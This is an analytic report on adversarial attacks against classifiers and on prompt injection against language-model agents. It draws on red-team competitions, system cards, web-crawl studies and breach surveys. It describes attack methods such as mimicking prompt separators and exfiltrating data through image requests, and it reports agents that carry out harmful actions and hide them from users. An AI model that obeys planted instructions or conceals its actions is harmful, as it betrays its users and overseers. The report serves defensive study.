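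An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient. In the spam example, raising *x*₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04, so the slope is 4. If the filter shows only "blocked" or "delivered", finding the slope takes many more attempts. OWASP calculates that an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week under a rate limit of one query a minute.

Obscuring the gradient is a less reliable defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Such defences made the standard attacks fail but didn't remove the weakness those attacks exploited.

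Attackers succeed much less often when their knowledge is incomplete. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. But repeated attempts make up for much of this difference. If an attacker sent five versions of a spam email, each with an independent 33% chance of getting through, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

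### The system around the classifier

After evaluating the security of a widely deployed product, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues wrote in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most academic studies attack a neural network on its own. A real filter usually has other parts, some of which use no machine learning.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe how Facebook filtered spam in layers. The first layer looked for automated activity, which stops many attempts to send test queries in bulk. The second checked whether the account was fake or hijacked, and the third whether it behaved like a normal user. The fourth then examined the content with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer could not tell which layer was responsible, and the same post could get different responses at different times.

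Suppose an altered image fools the content classifier 90% of the time, but the spammer has only a 50% chance of getting past each of the three earlier layers. If the layers are independent, the post gets through 0.9 × 0.5³ ≈ 11% of the time.

Adding parts to a system can also create weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes an image before it reaches the model. The resizing changed what the picture showed, so the model labelled the resized picture correctly, but the system's answer was wrong for the original.

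Network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic, are not designed to answer an outsider's queries, and their features constrain one another. For these reasons, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on them impractical and considers simple, blind changes to the traffic a more realistic threat. It also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new count.

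### A month of phishing pages

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands.

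In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 most imitated domains, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector had marked the others as uncertain only because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

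The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped the image on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 and the logo on 13. Some pages combined several tricks, and one misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd" to avoid matching a keyword. Phishers have used blurring and cropping for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

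A 2021 contest showed how far skill can replace computation. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all 70 combinations of page and detector, and the winners used only 320 queries, fewer than five per combination. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors, but this takes many queries and the ranking rewarded using few, so they relied instead on their knowledge of HTML, the language of web pages.

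However, query counts don't measure how much work an attack takes. The winning pair submitted their last entry on day 42, after waiting to see how others did, while the person who came third needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the detectors returned an exact probability for each page.

### Malware, spam, comments and faces

Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks among published case studies, chiefly in MITRE's ATLAS. One of the clearest technical failures was Cylance's malware scanner, which contained a list of features that marked files as safe, to prevent false alarms. People who reverse-engineered the product found the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the scanner then classified as harmless. They could do this because Cylance had to give its customers the software, so anyone could study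 it. Spammers' "good word" attack, which researchers had described by 2005, works in the same way.

Proofpoint's spam filter revealed information differently, by adding data about its assessment to the emails it processed. Outsiders used this data to train a copy of the model, then found messages that fooled both the copy and the original. This was a transfer attack in practice, but it defeated only one part of Proofpoint's system. In both cases the people who found the flaw reported it to the company, so neither case shows that criminals used it.

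Criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. They stole people's photographs, animated them with deepfake software to respond like a live person, and obtained $77 million. This fits a broad definition of evasion, but the fraudsters presented a whole false face and did not need to find a tiny change to a real one. Raff and colleagues argue that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have prevented the fraud more reliably than a better face model.

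Researchers designed a comparable attack, a printed patch on a hat that stops a system from recognising the wearer. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one they had used, and a guard would notice it. All these cases date from before 2025.

Users can attack content filters by hand, using only queries. One of the 139 practitioners surveyed for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share the results with others.

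### What practitioners reported

In the same survey, 24 people (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI system. Grosse and colleagues asked for details and sorted the answers:

| Reported circumvention | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning (tampering with training data) | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

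Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. That leaves one fairly clear case, in which people had adapted their job applications to a screening system. The table misses at least one case, the comment-testing example, because the respondent mentioned it in answer to another question.

Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that attackers could not reach the model's input data (11 answers) or that the attack did not fit their use of the model (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. People at IT-security companies rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did, plausibly because their products face attackers every day.

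A 2020 survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues covered 28 organisations. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, and their main worry was poisoning. Raff and colleagues add that only six had staff they were ready to assign to making models more robust. A newer questionnaire, in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), asks whether people have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project. That question is too broad to update the count of evasions, because respondents could also answer yes because of a data breach.

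### Are gradient attacks rare or just hard to see?

The usual explanation for the lack of gradient attacks is that simpler tricks are good enough. Raff and colleagues point out that attackers can buy "packing" software, which scrambles a malicious program's contents and gets it past antivirus products, so they have little reason to study the classifier. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument in 2022. He said most of the effort in such an attack went into building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than into the calculation. Coding agents have probably made that work easier since then.

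The objection is that a successful subtle attack would leave no trace, and it applies to the phishing study for two reasons. The researchers saw only pages that had made the detector uncertain. If a phisher had used gradients well, the detector would have confidently accepted the page, and no analyst would have looked at it. They also chose their 100 examples by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Researchers can't tell even from a suspicious page whether its maker calculated the change or guessed. When asked in a 2023 presentation whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

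Phishing pages also come to light when victims and banks report them. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues studied how people reacted to a set of pages that included real phishing pages a production detector had missed. But a victim's report shows only that the filter failed, not how the page got past it.

Subtle attacks could still be worth the extra effort if crude tricks made victims suspicious. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* with 126 people and pages that had evaded a real detector. Participants easily recognised some of the pages as phishing, but other pages fooled most participants. A phisher can therefore keep the crude pages that work and discard the rest, so gradient-based methods would add little.

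Attackers who have the model can use its gradient to search more efficiently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the gradient was good at identifying which positions in a file to change. Attackers without a gradient can change positions at random and keep the changes that work best. This takes more trials, but for many purposes the extra effort is small.

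There is therefore good evidence that simple tricks often work, but much weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. Random checks of accepted inputs, which Raff and colleagues recommend to every operator, would help. If a company checked 1,000 random accepted pages and found no evasions, it could be about 95% confident that evasions made up less than 0.3% of the pages it accepted. At 300,000 accepted pages a month, that would still allow up to 900 evasions, so ruling out a rare attack would take a much larger sample.

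### When a robust classifier is worth the cost

Companies can train a classifier to resist small changes to its inputs, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, and favour the robust model by assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 5% + 1% = 5.95%. The robust model is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is less than one percentage point below 95%.

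This result depends on treating all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then by the same calculation the robust model can lose almost nine points. The ratio could be even higher for a bank's fraud detector. The calculation leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model.

Raff and colleagues think the case for robust models is strongest when attackers can study the classifier itself, because someone has stolen it or because the company ships it to customers, as antivirus companies do. In other cases they prefer measures that make testing harder for attackers, such as requiring a credit card to register or retraining the model every few months so that an attack that works today may fail after the next update.

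## How easily can a model be made to follow an attacker's instructions?

An evasion attack makes a classifier give a wrong label, but a language model can also carry out a task set by someone other than its user, which can do real damage if the model controls a mailbox or a browser. The attacker has to get text in front of the model and word it so that the model acts on it. In a public contest in late 2025, participants needed about 12 to 200 attempts per success, depending on the model. Yet most of the planted instructions researchers have found on the public web are nuisances, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away.

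### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, an attacker can type something that the database executes as a command. Programmers solved this by putting a placeholder in the query and sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value and never as a command.

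In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why this solution does not work for language models. A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. If a recruiter's program tells a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model may follow the hidden instruction.

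Developers can make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions by putting tags around outside material, training the model to prioritise the developers' instructions, or running a second program that looks for injections. But the model processes the tags as tokens too, so they influence its answer without guaranteeing that it will ignore instructions inside them. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

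### Who attacks and who is harmed

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the application. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of a user who gets a medical AI assistant to open another patient's records. This harms the other patient and the company that runs the assistant.

In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text for an innocent user's assistant to read. The attacker needs no account with the service. The harm usually falls on the user or the user's employer.

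In a jailbreak, the user is again the attacker, but tries to get past the model developer's rules rather than the application builder's. The harm is to the developer's reputation or to people affected by the output, such as the target of a scam. A message that breaks both sets of rules is both a jailbreak and a direct injection.

A jailbreak takes little more than an account and some patience. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of its baseline attempts and 78.5% when the conversation ran several turns. At the higher rate, an attacker would need only one or two conversations. It is harder to say how often people try, because the conversations are in the providers' logs. Sysdig recorded role play among users of stolen access, which suggests that much of the demand for forbidden output comes from people seeking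 entertainment, though such users are hardly typical.

### An email passes through an assistant

In this invented example, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. The assistant can read the mailbox, search the company's documents and send messages. An attacker has sent what looks like a newsletter. One paragraph, addressed to the assistant, asks it to find a contract and send the text to an outside address. The attack succeeds only if four things happen:

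1. The assistant retrieves the email. A spam filter may remove it first, or the assistant may open only messages from known contacts.
2. The model complies. It may instead summarise the paragraph as part of the newsletter, or warn the user about it.
3. The software permits the actions. An assistant that can't search documents has no way to get the contract, and one that must ask before sending anything gives the user a chance to refuse.
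4. The text of the contract has a way out. Besides email, it could leave in a web address that the assistant opens, or in a request for an image on the attacker's server. The company can block addresses it has not approved.

If the assistant reads the newsletter half the time, the model follows the attacker's instructions 3% of the time, the software always permits the actions, and data can be sent out half the time, the attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.03 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75% of cases. Better training might reduce the 3% to 1%. Removing the assistant's access to documents reduces the attack's success rate to zero.

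Some attacks do harm without any data leaving the company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake marketing email that tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The assistant needs only permission to mark email as read, which looks harmless.

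### Two public competitions

The largest sets of injection attempts come from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked anonymised agents with simulated tools. Automated judges decided whether each attack had worked, and experts from AISI and its US counterpart could review disputed cases. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition, which covered only indirect injection.

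| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The tasks, models and rules differed between the competitions, so the similar rates do not show that models stayed equally vulnerable. For the spring competition, the researchers also report a success rate of 12.7% per session. A session could contain several attempts, and the average was between three and four attempts if the two sets of totals match.

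In spring, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Part of the overall gap may come from the choice of scenarios, since one of the four categories had no indirect attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries. The test replayed a selection of 4,700 attacks that had already worked in the competition, so a beginner without such a collection would need far more queries.

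The later competition defined success more strictly. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, but against Opus in only 13.

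These rates come from well-informed attackers. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. They also didn't have to get the agent to open the message. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the agent had only one turn.

The counting method could instead make the overall success rate too low, because attempts that contestants didn't submit for judging counted as failures. Contestants saw each response before choosing whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Most of the unsubmitted attempts probably did fail, because contestants had every reason to submit a success.

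Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so contestants did not run out of attacks that worked. They could also reuse attacks, and one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Imitating the markers that separate the parts of a prompt was among the most effective strategies against both GPT and Claude, which shows that such markers give little protection on their own.

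Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker can exploit this by practising in private. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model. Someone who tests emails on their own account and sends only the ones that work could therefore succeed far more than 0.5% of the time against Opus, if the victim's assistant is set up similarly. Practising elsewhere also weakens one of David C's suggestions, to watch for failed tool calls while an attacker refines the attack, because those failures won't appear in the victim's logs.

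Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also announces a three-week public bounty for injections against production agents, which should test more of the software around the model.

### How a low rate adds up

Repeated attempts on a model are seldom independent, and several published tests show how much this affects the chance of at least one success. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported by the technology news site The Decoder. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic. Those for Opus 4.6 come from SuperAlign, which reports Anthropic's tests of an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The last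 column shows the chance of at least one success if every attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as the first.

| Model | First attempt | Later attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

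The measured rates are lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeeded 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The first attempt would succeed 5% of the time on average, but 100 attempts would break only 50% of the scenarios, instead of the 99% expected if every scenario had a 5% success rate.

A hundred attempts still raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 more than 13-fold, so a test that reports only the first attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. An attacker can try again for almost nothing by sending another email or changing a web page. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a busy agent may read thousands of outside inputs a day.

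### The 2026 system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that resistance to prompt injection was where the model had improved most in its tests of agents. The card's comparison of models on a Gray Swan benchmark gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

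| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded less often when given 15 attempts against Opus 5 than when given one against GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company that picks a less resistant model accepts much more risk. The earlier figures for Opus 4.5 may come from a different set of attacks and should not be compared with those in the table.

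Anthropic chose which results to publish about its competitors, although an outside firm built the benchmark. Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks contestants used against that developer's models, so developers can train on them. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only to the kinds of attack contestants favour.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Opus 5 operated a web browser in Anthropic's own software, attacks succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The scenarios were not a random sample of real situations, but even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. A new kind of attack could also succeed more often.

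Part of the protection comes from software around the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, an automated attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced the rate to 7.6%, and its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%, close to the rate for Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards.

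Safeguards helped less when the agent controlled a whole computer, reducing the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. A success rate measured in one setting can therefore mislead a buyer who plans to use the model in another.

### Demonstrations and victims

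EchoLeak is the best-known demonstration of an indirect injection against a widely used product. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send out internal data without the user clicking anything. The data left through a request for an image, one of the exits described above. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

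EchoLeak showed that an attack could pass all four points in a real product, but not that any criminal had used such an attack. The same is true of other published attacks on production systems, such as those by Johann Rehberger, whose work Dziemian and colleagues cite.

In March 2026, intruders stole METR's key by directly asking for it from an agent whose dashboard was open to strangers. They didn't need to deceive the agent, because it held the key and answered anyone who could reach it. The case is therefore as much about access control as about prompt injection.

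Victims of a well-made indirect injection may never report it. In the deadline example, the user would blame the assistant for a poor summary, if they noticed the missing email at all. To recognise the attack, someone would have to read both the original message and the record of the assistant's actions. The small number of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that leaves victims with a bill.

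### Instructions planted on web pages

Web pages are easier to check for prompt injection than private mailboxes. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312.

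The researchers sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by requesting random or excessive output | 8,894 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
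| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Only 13 of the injections tried to steal data. Another 157 contained commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them. Site owners wrote most of the others to interfere with or turn away the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections and visitors wrote only 1.8%, for instance in comments. These figures give little support to the common worry that attackers will plant instructions on other people's websites.

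Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injected instructions, testing 100 different injections with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in only 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones.

Models also complied more often when they received a page as plain text (3.9% of trials) than when they received its HTML code (1.1%). Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. A developer who strips out the code to save tokens may therefore make the agent easier to fool. However, a fifth of the HTML trials failed with an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the comparison makes HTML look somewhat safer than it is.

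In six trials, the model flagged the injection but still followed it, so a warning in the answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

Google reached much the same conclusion in April 2026 after a similar search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, advertising, requests for better summaries and attempts to deter AI agents, including one page that leads them to an endless stream of text. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

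Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether this means a few dozen more pages or many thousands. The rise fits Google's expectation that such attacks will become more common as agents become more useful targets, but three months is a short period to judge a trend from.

Both searches could miss injections because they relied on known wording and on an archive that leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to the archive. Most importantly, an attacker who wants one company's contracts would email that company and would have no reason to publish the attack on a web page. The searches are good evidence that the public web contains little serious prompt injection, but they can't show how much of it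 arrives by email.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because language models lack the separation between instructions and data that prevents SQL injection. Gavish (2026) agrees in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem once and then forget it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that a complete solution may never come.

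The results for Opus 5 are consistent with this view, because David C's argument is about guarantees, and a success rate of 2.0%, or even zero in 129 scenarios, is not a guarantee. But the results also show that the remaining risk can become much smaller in a year. Schneier on Security calls prevention impossible in general but notes rapid progress in specific cases.

If a model can never be guaranteed to refuse an attacker's instructions, the other three points in the email example deserve more attention. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its special powers tricks into using them. He recommends ordinary software that restricts the agent's actions whatever the model outputs, and cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

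Under this rule, the assistant in the example could do nothing with the company's documents after opening the newsletter, because the company would not give the sender access to them either. The rule would also stop an assistant that has just read a stranger's email from looking up the right price list or drafting a reply based on internal records. According to The Record, the person who proposed it acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

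Other designs are meant to keep more of the agent's usefulness by separating planning from reading. David C points to one that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "read today's emails, summarise them, show the summary". A second model reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. Instructions in the newsletter can't add a search for contracts, because the plan was complete before any model read them.

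Microsoft's FIDES also relies on tracking data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This approach, known as information-flow control, labels data by origin or sensitivity and blocks any action the labels do not allow. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker cannot get around them by rewording the injection, as long as the labels and rules are correct.

These designs protect a model's actions better than its answers. The second model can still produce a false summary, and if it reads all the emails together, instructions in the newsletter could make it omit the one about the deadline. Giving it each email separately would prevent that trick, but would require more requests and stop the model from connecting related messages.

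They also work badly when the user wants the agent to take instructions from what it reads. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the full plan can't be written until a model has read the email. The software then has to refuse or ask the user to approve each step, and a user who approves dozens of steps a day may stop reading them.

Researchers know less about how well such designs hold up in everyday use than about how well attacks work. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for tasks where even a small remaining risk is unacceptable.

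## Which attacks appear most often in breach surveys and incident records?

Tests can show which attacks work, but researchers have to survey victims or collect incident reports to find out which happen most often. In IBM's annual survey, organisations with breached AI systems most often name compromised apps, programming interfaces and plug-ins, along with badly configured cloud services in 2026. But the survey covers only data breaches, and its 2025 list of attack types has no category for stolen computing time, copied models or overloaded servers.

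### A survey of organisations that had already been breached

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, collects the data for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. IBM sponsors the research, then analyses and publishes the results. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon held 3,470 interviews with security staff, chief executives, finance managers and others at 600 organisations. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations, all of which had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

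In 2025, 13% of the 600 organisations (about 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application. In 2026 the figure was 21% (about 126 organisations), according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

These percentages cover only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so they do not measure how common AI breaches are among all companies. If 10% of all companies had a data breach in a year, and 21% of those involved an AI system, then 2.1% of all companies had an AI breach. If 30% had a data breach, the figure would be 6.3%.

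The rise from 13% to 21% comes from two non-random samples, and IBM warns that margins of error do not apply to its data. If the samples had been random, the rise would be too large to attribute to chance. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year. More companies may have suffered AI breaches because more of them use AI, or companies may have become better at recognising them. IBM (2025) reported that a further 8% did not know whether they had had an AI breach. If all of them had, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%.

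An AI breach in this survey does not have to involve an attacker. IBM defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, so a database left open by mistake can qualify even if nobody copies it. Of all the breaches in the 2026 survey, 23% resulted from human error and 22% from IT failures (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*).

Two other figures are easy to confuse with the 21%. One in four malicious breaches in 2026 involved attackers who used AI, for instance to impersonate someone with a deepfake, which is different from attacking a deployed model. Another 2026 figure is that 43% of security incidents involved "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. In 2025 IBM counted shadow AI separately from breaches of approved systems. If it did so again, the 21% may exclude attacks on models that employees ran on open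 servers without permission.

IBM seems to use a wider definition of an AI incident in its cost figures. In *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, Joos (2026) gives an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. The overall average is $4.99 million, which would require about 46% of the breaches to involve AI, more than twice the 21% of companies that reported a breach of an AI system. The $5.33 million figure probably includes incidents involving shadow AI, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of an attack on a deployed model.

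### Attack types and root causes

The 2025 report breaks AI incidents down by type. Organisations could give more than one answer. The last two columns show approximate numbers of organisations and shares of the whole sample, calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI incident | Organisations | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 | 3.9% |
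| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | 3.1% |
| Evasion | 21% | 16 | 2.7% |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | 2.2% |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | 2.0% |

Only about six more organisations reported model inversion, in second place, than prompt injection, in fourth, so a few different answers could have changed the order. The numbers are also small enough for IBM to call evasion "relatively rare" elsewhere in the same report, although a fifth of organisations with an AI incident reported it.

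Supply chain compromise may have come first partly because the category is so broad. It could include theft of access, such as when a customer's API keys leaked from OpenCode Console, as well as attacks on software, such as when a company installed a plug-in someone had tampered with.

An incident in which an employee published the company's own API key would not fit any of the five types well. The report lists compromised credentials and denial-of-service attacks among the ways breaches in general begin, but its breakdown for AI includes neither. The survey therefore cannot show whether stolen keys are more common than prompt injection, or whether anyone overloads models at all.

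IBM (2026) comes a little closer to measuring access-control attacks. Its two leading causes of AI breaches are compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, at 27% each (about 34 organisations each). A misconfiguration could be a model server without a password, but also a folder of training data that anyone can read. Joos gives a lower figure of about one in five for these entry points, which does not match IBM's own announcement.

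IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes from these causes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems and not from flaws in a specific model. The figures support "many" but nothing stronger, because the two causes account for at most 54% of AI breaches, and only if no organisation gave both. At least 46% therefore had some other cause.

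IBM's widely repeated 2025 figure that 60% of AI incidents led to compromised data may count some organisations twice. The detailed results list unauthorised access to sensitive data at 31% and loss of data integrity at 29%, which add up to 60%, but an organisation could report both. If IBM added the two, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

### What the 92% can and cannot show

Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach in 2026 lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, down from 97% in 2025. These controls include multifactor authentication and role-based access, which gives each employee only the permissions their job requires.

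The fall from 97% to 92% is weak evidence of progress because the counts are small. About two of the 78 organisations had proper controls in 2025, and about ten of the 126 did in 2026.

The 92% also means little until one knows how many of the other organisations lacked controls. If 92% of them did too, the controls would have made no visible difference. IBM reports that only 40% of organisations in the 2026 survey used access controls on AI models and data, which implies that 60% did not. Out of every 1,000 organisations, with one in five reporting an AI breach:

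- 200 had an AI breach, of which 184 lacked controls and 16 had them.
- 600 lacked controls, so their rate of AI breaches was 184 ÷ 600 = 31%.
- 400 had controls, so their rate was 16 ÷ 400 = 4%.

On these figures, an organisation without controls was almost eight times as likely to report an AI breach as one with them. If 21% is used instead of one in five, the rates are 32% without controls and 4% with them.

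However, the calculation combines answers to two differently worded questions, one about "proper" access controls and the other about any access controls. A company that protects its model with a password but not with multifactor authentication could say both that it uses access controls and that it lacks proper ones. If Ponemon had asked everyone about proper controls, the share without them would probably have been higher than 60%. The table shows how much the result depends on that share.

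| Share of all organisations without proper controls | AI breach rate without them | AI breach rate with them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 4% | 7.7 |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 3.8 |
| 85% | 22% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 92% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

Two questions that sound almost the same got answers 24 percentage points apart in IBM's 2025 report. In that report, 63% of organisations had no governance policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, but 87% had no governance policies or processes "to mitigate AI risk".

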